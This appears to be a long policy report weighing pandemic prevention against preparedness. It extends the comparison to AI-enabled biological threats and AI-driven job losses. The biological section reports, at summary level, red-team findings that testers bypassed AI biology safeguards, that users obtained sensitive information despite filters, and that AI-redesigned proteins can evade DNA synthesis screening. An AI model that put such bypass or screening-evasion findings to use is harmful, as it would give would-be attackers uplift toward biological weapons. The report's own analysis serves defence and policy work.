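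The best evidence that the vaccines worked comes from randomised trials. In Pfizer's trial of about 43,000 people, 162 people in the placebo group and 8 in the vaccinated group fell ill with COVID-19. Estimates of lives saved are much less certain because they depend on a guess at how many people would have died without vaccines. Glennerster and colleagues' chapter uses a figure of more than 14 million in the first year. A 2025 study by John Ioannidis and colleagues estimated only about 2.5 million over more than four years, partly because it assumed that fewer infected people would have died. Estimates for the American economy also range from $1.8 trillion to $9.9 trillion in a study cited by *Economic Impacts of Initiating Vaccination at 3 Months vs. 6 Months*.

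Even 2.5 million lives are worth more than $3 trillion at the value per life that Glennerster and colleagues use, many times the roughly $100 billion the world spent on COVID-19 vaccines in 2021. The case for buying the vaccines therefore holds whichever estimate is right, but the case for spending tens of billions more to get them sooner depends on the estimate, because a lower toll makes each month of delay less harmful.

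Two recent outbreaks show how much depends on having a candidate vaccine ready in advance. When Marburg virus broke out in Rwanda in 2024, the Sabin Vaccine Institute supplied more than 2,700 doses of an experimental vaccine, and health workers began receiving it within 10 days (*Fast-Tracking Vaccine Manufacturing*). When Bundibugyo virus, a species of Ebola, began spreading in the Democratic Republic of the Congo in 2026, no vaccine against it was as far along. In August, the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), an international fund for vaccine development, was still paying for laboratory work on a fifth candidate (CEPI, *African Bundibugyo ebolavirus vaccine candidate to be advanced to clinical trials*, 2026). By 13 September the outbreak had more than 7,200 confirmed cases and 3,500 deaths (CEPI, *New research set to strengthen epidemic intelligence and modelling*,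 2026).

The vaccine does not explain the whole difference. Rwanda's outbreak had only 66 cases, and isolation and contact tracing probably did most to end it. Nobody has shown that the Marburg vaccine prevents the disease. The comparison still shows that earlier research can cut the wait for a usable candidate vaccine from many months to days.

### South Korea and Taiwan

In the rankings, laboratories and drills did little to predict deaths, but two places that had rehearsed for a coronavirus did very well at first. In 2015 one traveller brought MERS to South Korea. Hospitals were slow to recognise it, the government at first withheld the names of affected hospitals, and 186 people caught it, 38 of whom died. The government then gave its disease agency more authority and more outbreak investigators. Parliament allowed regulators to authorise unapproved tests in an emergency and investigators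 to trace contacts using phone and bank card records.

In December 2019 South Korean officials rehearsed their response to an unknown pneumonia brought from China. COVID-19 reached the country in January. A week after the first case, officials met test manufacturers, and regulators authorised the first commercial kit on 4 February. By the end of that month South Korea was testing more than 10,000 people a day. Cases linked to a church in Daegu pushed new infections to about 900 a day, but they fell below 100 within about two weeks without a national lockdown.

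After SARS infected about 350 people in Taiwan in 2003, the government set up a permanent command centre that could direct ministries and hospitals in an epidemic. On 31 December 2019 its inspectors began boarding flights from Wuhan to check passengers. It also banned mask exports, rationed supplies and helped factories raise output from about 2 million masks a day to more than 10 million.

By the end of 2021, reported COVID-19 deaths per 100,000 people were about 4 in Taiwan and 11 in South Korea, compared with about 250 in the United States. It is unclear how much of this gap the preparations caused. Taiwan and South Korea could control their borders, and many people there wore masks before anyone told them to. Japan had no SARS or MERS outbreak to learn from and also had few deaths. Analysts also choose Taiwan and South Korea as examples because their responses went well. Canada lost 44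 people to SARS and held a public inquiry, yet its COVID-19 death rate by the end of 2021 was about 80 per 100,000, seven times South Korea's.

The most convincing comparison is between South Korea in 2015 and in 2020, because its borders, culture and wealth hardly changed in those five years. MERS and COVID-19 are different diseases, so the comparison is imperfect. But a law passed in response to MERS allowed a COVID-19 test that the country was using within weeks. This is good evidence that the preparations made testing faster, but only moderate evidence about how many lives they saved.

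Containment also did not last without vaccines. When the virus spread widely in Taiwan in May 2021, only about 1% of people had received a vaccine dose, and roughly 800 died. Hong Kong, which had also experienced SARS, had few deaths until early 2022, when the Omicron variant killed about 9,000 people, mostly elderly and not fully vaccinated. South Korea had vaccinated most of its old people before Omicron arrived. More than 25,000 people still died there in 2022, but its death rate that year was well below Hong Kong's.

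### Britain's influenza plan

Britain also had a plan and ranked highly for preparedness. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's first report, published in July 2024, concluded that the country had prepared for "the wrong pandemic". Its main strategy dated from 2011 and dealt with influenza. Officials expected the disease to spread whatever they did, so they planned to treat the sick and cope with the deaths. They had given little thought to mass testing, large-scale contact tracing or closing borders, which were central to East Asia's early response.

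Hallett accepted that influenza deserved priority but thought it should not have crowded out almost everything else. Officials had rehearsed a coronavirus outbreak in 2016, in a MERS exercise called Alice. Participants asked for a briefing on South Korea's experience and for work on quarantine, but this did not lead to a system for testing and isolating people on a large scale. Britain had also spent about £560 million on influenza drugs, which do nothing against a coronavirus. The drugs might have been worth the cost in an influenza pandemic, so their failure in 2020 does not prove that buying them was a mistake, but it does show the risk of preparing for only one disease.

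### Why a vaccine travels better than a plan

The British government lacked a workable testing system, but it was the first in the West to approve a fully tested COVID-19 vaccine. Oxford University had already made a MERS vaccine using the same method as its COVID-19 vaccine, and a small task force signed contracts early. General national weakness therefore does not fully explain Britain's poor planning.

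Most of the expertise a vaccine requires goes into developing it. Scientists in Germany or Massachusetts do the difficult work once, and a nurse in Chile can then use the result without knowing how they did it. Contact tracing, by contrast, needs thousands of people in each country to do their jobs well every day, and the public to cooperate. National preparedness scores measure plans, not how well people carry them out, and they leave out the protection one country's research gives to others.

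The difference is one of degree, because somebody still has to buy the vaccine, deliver it and persuade people to accept it. COVAX, the scheme meant to supply poorer countries, could sign contracts only for as much money as it already held, so rich countries got ahead of it. Reserved capacity can also fail. The US government had paid Emergent BioSolutions to keep a factory ready, but contamination there ruined millions of doses of Johnson & Johnson's vaccine in 2021.

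Part of the contrast comes from the methods. Economists who model a vaccine programme usually assume that governments will run it competently, whereas the country comparisons include the effects of governments' mistakes. Contact tracing would also show very large returns in a model that assumed it was done perfectly.

### The state of vaccine programmes in 2026

CEPI and the G7 governments want to have vaccines, treatments and tests ready within 100 days of identifying a new pandemic threat. One model, reported in *100-Day Mission for Future Pandemic Vaccines*, suggests that vaccines on that schedule would have prevented 8.3 million COVID-19 deaths if countries had also restricted contact effectively. Another estimates a 27.5% chance of a pandemic as bad as COVID-19 within ten years, or 8.1% if vaccines were ready within 100 days. The benefits in both models depend on a capacity that does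 not exist yet. According to the International Pandemic Preparedness Secretariat's *100 Days Mission Implementation Report* (2026), the target is out of reach in many areas, and investment has been falling.

The United States has made the largest cuts. The government closed Project NextGen, which funded better COVID-19 vaccines, and a network of centres looking for antiviral drugs. Madad reports in *Why Defunding mRNA Vaccine Research Is a Catastrophic Mistake* that Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, also ended nearly $500 million of mRNA vaccine research. That is more than the government spent on the research behind the mRNA vaccines in the decades before 2020. Fleming, Smith and colleagues traced coronavirus vaccine grants from 2020 to 2025 and found an early surge, then a shift towards vaccines against many coronaviruses at once, and finally a steep decline.

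Some advance work on pandemic vaccines continues. The Institute for Protein Design's *First vaccine targeting SARS virus family enters human trials* (2026) announced a trial of a vaccine designed to protect against the group of viruses that includes those behind SARS and COVID-19. Such a vaccine could protect the most vulnerable people while companies make one matched to the new virus. If the matched vaccine took 250 days, the broader one could more than halve deaths in a typical upper-middle-income country, according to CEPI's *New study shows all-in-one coronavirus vaccines could save millions of lives*, though CEPI funds these vaccines. CEPI (2026) announced in September that Ethiopia, Norway and Britain had pledged $240 million for its next five-year plan. The European Union also pays about €160 million a year, a tiny fraction of what Glennerster and colleagues propose, to reserve factories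 that could make 325 million doses.

### The comparison with prevention at the source

Bernstein and colleagues estimated that their measures against spillover would cost about $20 billion a year, but could not say how many outbreaks these would stop. The table shows how effective the measures would have to be to match the return on vaccine capacity, using Glennerster and colleagues' estimate of $712 billion in yearly losses and their programme's ratio of 15, or 4 if nobody rents the factories.

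| Prevention at the source | Yearly cost | Share of losses it must avert to match a ratio of 4 | Share it must avert to match a ratio of 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full package | $20 billion | 11% | 42% |
| Without closing wildlife farms, high estimate | $11.8 billion | 7% | 25% |
| Without closing wildlife farms, low estimate | $2.6 billion | 1.5% | 5.5% |

The full package is unlikely to match the return on vaccine capacity, because so little of it targets influenza. The cheaper measures could plausibly match it, particularly if the ratio of 4 is closer to the truth.

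The evidence for vaccines is better than the evidence for preventing spillover, but only in part. Trials measured how well vaccines protect people, and we know how long they took to arrive in 2020 and 2021. The value of having them seven months sooner in a future pandemic is modelled, as are all the estimates for preventing spillover. A funder has reason to be more confident in vaccine capacity because its forecast relies on more solid measurements, but this doesn't prove that it does more good.

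The programme that Glennerster and colleagues propose would also leave most of the expected loss in place. They estimate that loss at $8.4 trillion in present value for the next major pandemic, and the programme would avert $539 billion of it, or about 6%, beyond what governments would avert anyway. Much of the rest would occur in the months before a vaccine is ready, or in pandemics for which nobody finds one. Stopping an outbreak at its source would prevent those losses as well.

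## How far the evidence carries over to AI-enabled biological threats

A natural pandemic begins when a virus passes from an animal to a person, whereas an AI-enabled attack would begin with someone who wants to cause harm and uses an AI system to make up for missing knowledge or skill. To apply the evidence on vaccines and disease control to such an attack, a funder needs to know how much AI would help the attacker and how the attacker would behave.

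### How much AI helps novices

Researchers call the extra ability a person gets from AI "uplift". Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) report the largest laboratory test of it in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. In the summer of 2025, they gave 153 people with little or no laboratory experience five tasks that model virus production, using a harmless virus. They randomly assigned participants to use either the internet alone or the internet and the leading chatbots of the time, with the chatbots' filters for dangerous requests switched off. Each person had up to 39 four-hour sessions and no teacher.

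Four of the 77 people with chatbots (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The chatbot group did better on four of the five individual tasks. From the pooled results, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single chatbot.

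The chatbots of mid-2025 did not turn novices into competent virologists, but the trial by Hong and colleagues was too small to rule out a useful amount of help. They had expected about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the chatbot group to finish. Because so few did, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. It also did not test obtaining materials or setting up a laboratory, both of which a real attacker would have to do.

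*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) re-examined the participants' notebooks and chat records and found that the chatbots had often given wrong advice on a planning step done at a computer. The original analysis had counted 56 participants as getting this step right, but only 29 of them used a workable plan. Twelve succeeded, which is 41% of 29 but only 21% of 56. Models released in 2026 no longer make the same mistakes, so a repeat of the trial would probably find more uplift. The 41% may overstate how often the others would have succeeded with a workable plan, though, because those who had one were probably more careful.

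Some biologists think a lack of hands-on skill was never much protection. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, argue that the simplest forms of misuse need only basic laboratory skills. The trial partly supports this view, since more than half of the internet group completed one hands-on task that experts had expected most beginners to fail. But about 94% of all participants did not complete the core sequence in eight weeks.

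AI helps novices far more with work done entirely at a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult biology questions and design problems, and those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. The novices with AI also beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores, although the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes a question. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2025 that novices with AI were almost five times as likely as those with only the internet to write a feasible laboratory plan for recreating a virus.

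### How much AI helps trained people

Hong and colleagues recruited only novices, but people with some training are more worrying because they can ask better questions and notice wrong answers. Most of the evidence on them comes from AI developers' own tests.

In April 2026 Anthropic reported a trial in which biologists with doctorates wrote plans for a catastrophic attack. Those using its Claude Mythos Preview model scored 0.64 on average, compared with 0.37 for those with only the internet. No plan was fully workable. In June Anthropic judged that its next model, Mythos 5, could significantly help well-resourced attackers if it had no safeguards. It still thought the model could not replace the rare experts needed to develop a new kind of weapon, but said this was much less clear than for earlier models.

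In September, Anthropic asked outside specialists to rate Mythos 5.1's help from 0 to 4. The biologists' median score was 2, meaning that the model saves an expert meaningful time and fills gaps in neighbouring fields. Nobody gave it a 4, the level of a world-leading expert. Knowledgeable users caught the model's mistakes, but others carried them forward. In a separate exercise, teams planned how to defend a crop against an imaginary engineered disease. Graders could not reliably tell the plans of general biologists using AI from those of specialists using it, so AI seems to close much of the gap between the two groups.

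A company that sells a model is not an ideal judge of its dangers. MCNAIR, an outside group that reviewed the Mythos 5.1 decision, wants newer tests and independent assessment. The reported cases of misuse are easier to interpret than the ratings. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) lists biological misuse among the activities the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026, and CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI* (2026) reports that the company blocked scientists whose work could have supported biological weapons. These five cases do not prove that anyone was building a weapon, because the same research can have peaceful aims, but the people involved already had scientific training.

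The evidence suggests that AI gives novices modest help in the laboratory and substantial help with written tasks, and that it increasingly helps trained people. It is weakest on the most important questions, because Hong and colleagues tested AI from mid-2025 and most tests of trained people have assessed written plans rather than laboratory work.

### How an attack differs from a natural outbreak

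An attacker can study a country's vaccine stockpile before choosing which disease to spread. Suppose three diseases would kill 30 million, 20 million and 10 million people, and each is equally likely to cause the next natural pandemic. An attacker would choose the deadliest one that the stockpile doesn't cover.

| Defence | Average deaths in a natural pandemic | Deaths in an attack |
|---|---|---|
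| None | 20 million | 30 million |
| A vaccine that stops the worst disease | 10 million | 20 million |
| Masks that halve deaths from all three | 10 million | 15 million |

The vaccine and the masks are equally good against natural outbreaks, but the masks are better against an attacker, who can switch to a disease that has no vaccine. Chan, in *AI risks from non-state actors*, a Brookings Institution collection, adds that AI could help unskilled attackers predict countermeasures and revise their plans. An attacker who can switch to any disease is the worst case, because real attackers can't obtain or handle every disease, and most terrorists have preferred guns and bombs.

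An attacker can also strike in several places at once. If infections double every three days, ten simultaneous releases put an epidemic about ten days ahead of where one release would. Health agencies must also divide their attention among the outbreaks, and countries hit at the same time cannot send each other outbreak teams as easily.

Past frequencies are a poor guide to the risk of biological attacks. Glennerster and colleagues could use four centuries of epidemics to estimate how often pandemics occur, but nobody has deliberately started a pandemic in the past 50 years. Even if the yearly chance of such an event were 5.8%, there would be a 5% chance of seeing none in 50 years, so the record is consistent with both a negligible risk and a large one. The record also comes from a world without capable AI.

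The best-known estimates come instead from surveys. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts for the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The median answer was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists on a difficult test. The institute found that a model had already done so. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, the institute's forecasting study linked to the laboratory trial, forecasters said a human-caused outbreak would be twice as likely if a future trial showed fivefold uplift. Once they had seen the trial's results and one another's forecasts, their estimates of biological risk moved closer together. All of these numbers are opinions, and before the trial the experts predicted that far more novices would finish than did.

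Some of the evidence about natural outbreaks carries over well. Infected people pass on a virus in the same way whether it came from a bat or a laboratory, so measurements of how masks, ventilation and testing reduce transmission still apply. Evidence about stopping spillover from animals does not carry over at all, because measures such as closing wildlife farms do not prevent a deliberate release.

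Attackers also differ in their resources. ScholarPeer's *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (2026) summarises a policy analysis of nine layers of defence. The analysts think governments may be able to block a lone attacker by cutting off information and materials, but would mostly have to deter a state weapons programme, which has its own scientists, suppliers and perhaps AI.

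### Safeguards and restricted access

Prevention at the source here means keeping AI systems from giving dangerous help, through refusals, filters and customer checks. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes two versions of the same underlying model. The public gets Fable, which has strong biology safeguards, while vetted organisations can apply to use Mythos for biomedical research. NTI's *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* (2026) notes that some companies also limit how quickly the public gets AI agents that can operate specialised biology software.

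Safeguards have improved but can still be bypassed. The UK AI Security Institute reported in 2025 that its testers had bypassed the safeguards of every system they examined. For biological misuse, the time they needed rose from about 10 minutes to more than 7 hours between two models released six months apart. A delay of that length would discourage many casual attackers but few determined ones. In Zhang and colleagues' study, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty in getting sensitive information despite the safeguards. The *Singapore Consensus* on AI safety research (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) likewise concludes that people can consistently get around the safeguards on models with dangerous biological abilities.

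Companies also make ordinary mistakes. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* that the filters did not cover these chats for about 11 months, until April 2026. Closing such a gap costs very little compared with the risk it removes.

Filters now cost little to run. Anthropic's first version raised computing costs by about 24%, and the company later reported one that adds about 1%. The larger burden falls on honest scientists. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* explains that the company launched the model with almost all biology questions blocked, because skilled attackers can disguise dangerous work as ordinary research. *Access versus catastrophe* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August the company cut the number of blocks by about 85% but still barred fields such as virology and toxicology. Blocking less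 makes the model more useful to cancer researchers, but it also makes disguised requests more likely to get through.

The largest weakness is that nobody can enforce filters on a model that people have downloaded. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues estimate that open-weight models trail the leading closed ones by 3 to 12 months, depending on the ability. They think removing dangerous material from the training data, which developers must do before release, is the safeguard hardest to strip from such models. Chan wants the United States and China to agree on common safeguards so that attackers cannot choose the more permissive country's models. Michael O'Hanlon, replying in the same collection, thinks this is worth trying but warns that laboratories and computers are much harder to inspect than nuclear plants.

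### Screening DNA orders

Synthesis screening takes place after an AI system has helped an attacker but before the attacker has a pathogen. It works regardless of which model the attacker used, including an open one, and even if they used none. It also costs little, because two nonprofit organisations, IBBIS and SecureDNA, offer free software that compares orders with lists of dangerous sequences. Suppliers mainly have to pay staff to investigate the orders it flags.

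Evidence on how well screening works is mixed. Members of the industry's voluntary screening group say they account for about 80% of the market. But when researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology placed disguised orders for parts of a dangerous virus, 36 of 38 suppliers filled them, the team reported in 2024. AI makes screening harder because it can redesign a dangerous protein so that its sequence no longer resembles the listed one. A team led by Microsoft found this flaw in screening software, worked with suppliers on a fix, and reported in 2025 that the improved software caught about 97% of the designs most likely to work. Anthropic tested Mythos 5.1 on a related problem and found that the model met all the criteria for getting past screening with a working design for only one of ten pathogens.

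Voluntary screening of DNA orders protects against attackers much less than its market share suggests. Even if companies with 95% of the market screen perfectly, an attacker will look for a supplier among the other 5%. Some laboratories can also make short pieces of DNA on their own machines.

The law had not solved this by late 2026. A 2024 US framework would have required federally funded researchers to buy from suppliers that screen, but it never bound suppliers in general. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to replace it within 90 days, but they missed the deadline. In September 2026 the physician Céline Gounder still saw no legal guardrails against misuse like that Anthropic had blocked, and pointed to gaps in DNA screening and in federal rules on risky research (Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*). Britain has published voluntary guidance, and the European Commission proposed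 binding rules in December 2025. A binding rule in the largest markets would probably do more than any improvement to the software, because it would remove the careless suppliers that an attacker needs.

### Detecting an outbreak early

Sequencing the genetic material in wastewater or nasal swabs can reveal a pathogen that nobody was looking for, so it is well suited to detecting an attack with an unexpected one. SecureBio's faster sequencing should give results eleven days sooner. If infections double every three days, health officials who act eleven days earlier face about a thirteenth as many infections. Ten simultaneous releases would put the epidemic ten days ahead of one started by a single release, which would cancel almost all of that gain.

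Wastewater testing has already given useful warnings, as when it revealed poliovirus in London and New York in 2022. But those tests looked for a known virus, and analysts have much less experience finding unknown ones. Most of the genetic material in sewage comes from harmless microbes, so analysts must sequence huge amounts to detect a rare new virus. Covering a whole country would also cost much more than SecureBio's current grant.

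Detection also saves lives only if it leads to a response. In early 2020 the United States knew that a new coronavirus existed but was slow to test for it. Spending on sequencing does the most good where a government already has the tests, masks and legal powers to act on a warning.

### Masks and clean air

The best large trial of masks in daily life took place in Bangladesh in 2020 and 2021, with about 340,000 adults in 600 villages. Free masks and encouragement raised proper mask-wearing from 13% to 42% and reduced symptomatic COVID-19 confirmed by blood tests by about 9%. Surgical masks reduced it by 11%, while cloth masks had no clear effect. Universal mask-wearing would presumably reduce it more, but the trial did not test this.

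Fitted respirators protect the wearer much better than the masks in that trial. US workplace regulators assume that a well-fitted half-face respirator cuts the airborne contaminants the wearer breathes in by a factor of ten. Reusable rubber respirators cost more than disposable masks but last for years. If a government bought one for each of 50 million essential workers at $40 each, including filters, it would spend $2 billion, or $200 million a year if they lasted ten years. The respirators would let hospitals, power stations and food suppliers keep working during an outbreak of almost any airborne disease, including one with no treatment.

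The main difficulty with masks is having them where people need them. In early 2020, US officials said the national stockpile held only about 1% of the 3.5 billion masks the country might need in a severe pandemic. Masks stored far from the people who need them are not much more useful than masks still on order, and a respirator leaks if it hasn't been fitted to its wearer. People also take masks off to eat, sleep and talk to their families, and many infections happen at home.

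Cleaning indoor air does not require the public's cooperation. Health researchers compared 169 primary schools in Georgia, in the United States, in late 2020 and found 39% fewer COVID-19 cases in those that had improved their ventilation. The schools chose whether to improve it, and careful schools probably took other precautions too. Randomised evidence of a benefit is weaker. A trial of ultraviolet lamps in Australian care homes, published in 2025, found about 9% fewer respiratory infections with the lamps in its main comparison, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Residents also caught infections in rooms without lamps, so treating every room might work better.

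Air cleaning costs far more than masks because every building needs equipment, electricity and maintenance, but it is useful every winter. Suppose filters cost $500 a year for each of 3 million American classrooms, or $1.5 billion a year. Seasonal influenza costs the United States about $11 billion a year by one estimate, so the filters would cover their cost if they prevented about 13% of that. They might, since children spread influenza widely, but nobody has measured the effect on that scale. If the filters also prevented colds and COVID-19, they could cover their cost while preventing less influenza.

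### Vaccines made quickly

Spare vaccine factories have an estimated return of roughly 4 to 15 times their extra cost against natural pandemics. They would also work against an attack if scientists could design a vaccine, so they cover more threats than a stockpile for one disease. But an attacker may choose a threat that is hard to design a vaccine for, as HIV has been. Glennerster and colleagues' estimate of an 80% chance that at least one vaccine succeeds is therefore too optimistic for a deliberate attack, though nobody knows by how much.

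Speed is an even greater difficulty. The international target is to have a vaccine within 100 days. An epidemic that doubles every three days could double 33 times in that period, enough in theory for one infection to become more infections than there are people in the world. The epidemic would slow earlier as it ran out of people to infect, but most of the harm would be done before the first dose. Other measures would have to slow the spread while scientists develop the vaccine.

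### When spread outruns deployment

Masks, clean air and sequencing work against many pathogens, so an attacker cannot defeat them just by choosing a different respiratory virus. This is the best reason for Zaremba and others to put them first in biological resilience. The chance of an attack is uncertain, but these measures also help in ordinary outbreaks and natural pandemics, so a large part of the return on this spending does not depend on an attack.

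They rarely stop an epidemic by themselves, however. Suppose each infected person infects three others, and infections double every three days. If masks prevent 35% of infections and clean air prevents 30% of the rest, each person still infects 3 × 0.65 × 0.7, or about 1.4, others. The epidemic continues, but now it doubles about every ten days. The value of that delay depends on when it starts:

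| Day on which the defences start to work | Infections on day 100, starting from one |
|---|---|
| 0 | About 1,000 |
| 30 | About 130,000 |
| 45 | About 1.5 million |
| 60 | About 17 million |
| Never | Most of the world |

Filters already running in a building work from day 0. A mask stockpile that takes six weeks to distribute after the alarm is over a thousand times less effective on this measure than identical masks that people already have. Spending on pathogen-agnostic defence should therefore favour providing equipment in advance over contracts to supply it later.

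Air cleaning and masks also fail against diseases that do not spread through the air, and against attacks on crops or livestock. A slow-acting disease could spread widely before anyone felt ill enough to put on a mask, so only detection or continuous air cleaning would help. Repeated attacks would run down supplies and make people less willing to keep taking precautions. All of these defences reduce the harm from an attack but do not make another one less likely.

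### Comparing them with another dollar on source control

The 2025 survey also gives a rough measure of what prevention might achieve. The experts thought that strong safeguards on models, mandatory DNA screening and withholding the weights of the most capable models would together lower the yearly chance from 1.5% to 0.4%. Suppose instead that a government spent the same sum on defences that cut the loss from every pandemic, natural or deliberate, by 10%. Glennerster and colleagues estimate that natural pandemics cost $712 billion a year. The table shows the yearly saving from each approach.

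| Loss from one attack | Controls work as the experts expect | Controls work half as well | Defences cut every loss by 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 trillion | $11 billion | $5.5 billion | $73 billion |
| $10 trillion | $110 billion | $55 billion | $86 billion |
| $50 trillion | $550 billion | $275 billion | $146 billion |

The 10% and the equal cost are both invented, but the pattern does not depend much on either. Preparedness is the better investment if attacks would be moderate in size, because most of its return comes from natural pandemics. Prevention is better if an attack could be much worse than COVID-19. When the loss is $10 trillion, the better choice depends on how well the controls hold.

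The conditions that favour preparedness hold partly for AI-enabled biological threats. The number of trained people who could misuse AI is growing, epidemics spread in stages that leave time to act, and defences against these threats also work against influenza. But deaths cannot be reversed, and controls at the source may not last until preparations are finished. Each purchase therefore has to be judged separately.

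Mandatory screening of DNA synthesis orders is a better investment than more spending on model filters, because it is cheap, relatively few suppliers serve the market, and it keeps working after someone publishes a model's weights. However, it counts as avoidance rather than preparedness.

Reusable respirators for essential workers are probably worth their cost, provided that employers hand them out and fit them in advance. They would cost around $200 million a year, which they would recover by cutting losses from natural pandemics by about 0.03%. Spare vaccine capacity is also worth its cost for natural outbreaks alone, although the last few billion dollars bring much lower returns than the first. Sequencing at large airports and in major cities is worth its modest cost where health agencies can act quickly.

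Three other investments are not clearly better than source control. Cleaning the air in every building would take years and tens of billions of dollars, and the randomised evidence for it is thin, so schools, hospitals and care homes should come first. Stockpiling a vaccine against one disease is a poor investment when an attacker can choose another, unless the disease is as dangerous as smallpox. Surveillance has little value in a country until its government can act on a warning.

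Some cheap source control measures remain, including testing models before release, filtering dangerous material out of the training data of open models, and checking that filters cover every user. They deserve funding before almost anything else because they cost little compared with the harm they could prevent. Spending more to make one company's filters slightly harder to fool achieves much less, since an attacker can wait a few months for an open model without them. AI companies can also pay for their own filters, so a foundation can usually do more by spending its money elsewhere.

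Prevention remains essential in biology because preparedness cannot protect people well against the worst attacks. Several new diseases released together could overwhelm the vaccine programme, the testing system and the stockpile at once, and many people could die before new defences arrived. The bottom row of the table covers losses of this kind, and there prevention saves about four times as much as preparedness. Prevention also gives governments time to prepare. If factories can make 5 million respirators a month, equipping 50 million workers takes ten months, and open models are only 3 to 12 months behind those of the leading companies. A government that orders the respirators when the leading companies first report a dangerous ability might finish in time. If it waits until the ability appears in an open model, it will be exposed for those ten months.

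## How far the evidence carries over to economic shocks from AI

Unlike flood damage, job losses caused by AI come with a benefit. A system that takes over an accountant's work also makes accounting cheaper for every customer, so preventing the job losses means giving up that benefit. The losses may also build up over years, with no single day on which a government would declare an emergency. They may be permanent too, because an employer who has automated a job has little reason to restore it, whereas a flooded shop takes its staff back when it reopens.

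The closest evidence comes from past cases in which workers permanently lost their jobs, mostly to import competition. It is stronger in one way than the evidence on floods and epidemics, because economists can follow thousands of workers through tax and payroll records and compare those who got help with similar workers who narrowly missed it.

### What AI has done to jobs so far

The headline US figures show little sign of a shock. Employers cut 6,000 jobs in November 2026, when analysts had expected them to add about 90,000, and the unemployment rate fell to 4.0% only because people left the labour force (Rainey, 2026, *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*). The labour force has shrunk by 1 million in a year, but retirement and lower immigration could have caused that without AI.

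The strongest sign of an effect is among young workers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used payroll records for millions of American workers up to June 2026. Among people aged 22 to 25, employment in AI-exposed occupations (those whose tasks AI can do) was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with other occupations. They had put the gap at 16% in November 2025. Experienced workers show no comparable gap. Employers mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more. The declines came in occupations where AI mainly takes over tasks instead of helping people do them.

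Brynjolfsson and colleagues call these results descriptive, not proof that AI is the cause. The gap shrinks when they account for education, some of the trends began before generative AI, and the payroll sample shows a larger gap than national surveys do. A relative gap can also open without any fall in the number of young people in exposed jobs. *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) finds a gap of roughly 12% using the national household survey, although that number had hardly changed.

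Evidence from Europe also suggests that AI may be affecting hiring. Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues report in *Generative AI* that permanent hires of young people in France have fallen more in occupations exposed to AI since late 2022. But fewer people are leaving their jobs too, and total employment at firms that use AI heavily does not differ significantly from employment elsewhere. Danish researchers found a similar decline among young workers, but it was unrelated to whether their employer had adopted AI, which suggests that something else may explain part of it.

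Other researchers have looked for job losses from AI and found no clear evidence of them. In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (2026), Fairlie and Wu found that unemployment among new graduates did not rise significantly in the summer of 2026 compared with previous summers, older graduates or young people without degrees. The result held when they included graduates who wanted a job but were not actively searching. Yale's Budget Lab also found no clear link between AI and employment in October, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026).

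These findings conflict less than they seem to, because a fall in hiring for jobs exposed to AI need not raise unemployment. A graduate who cannot get a programming job and works in a bar counts as employed. California's tracker has a similar gap, because it is built from unemployment insurance claims and people who were never hired usually cannot claim. Hyman, von Wachter and colleagues (2026), in *California AI-Unemployment Tracker (CAIT)*, found no statewide rise in claims from exposed occupations up to May 2026, but they did find increases among exposed graduates and in the San Francisco Bay Area.

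The number of such people could be large. In *1m+ missing jobs*, Irwin and Brown (2026) report an estimate that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than pre-pandemic growth would imply. Higher interest rates and the end of a pandemic hiring boom may explain some of the shortfall. AI has probably reduced the hiring of young people in some occupations, but nobody has yet detected an effect on total employment.

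### What forecasters expect

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of economists, AI specialists, skilled forecasters and the public, conducted between October 2025 and February 2026. The typical respondent in each group expected large advances in AI by 2030 but only slightly faster economic growth, at 2.5% a year. Economists gave a 14% chance to a "rapid" scenario in which AI outperforms people at most tasks by 2030. If that happened, they expected the share of American adults in the labour force to fall from 62.6% to 59.1% by 2030 and 55% by 2050. They attributed about half of the fall by 2050, or around 10 million jobs, to AI.

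Their range for 2050 in the rapid scenario was 45.5% to 61%, and the lower end would mean tens of millions of people leaving work. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, suggested in 2025 that AI could raise unemployment to 10–20% within five years. The labour economist Guy Berger is "reasonably confident" that persistent mass unemployment will not happen (*Thoughts on AI's Impact on the Labor Market, as of October 2026*, 2026), but expects unpleasant disruption spread over years and probably decades. This is close to Narayanan and Kapoor's view that economies absorb new technology slowly.

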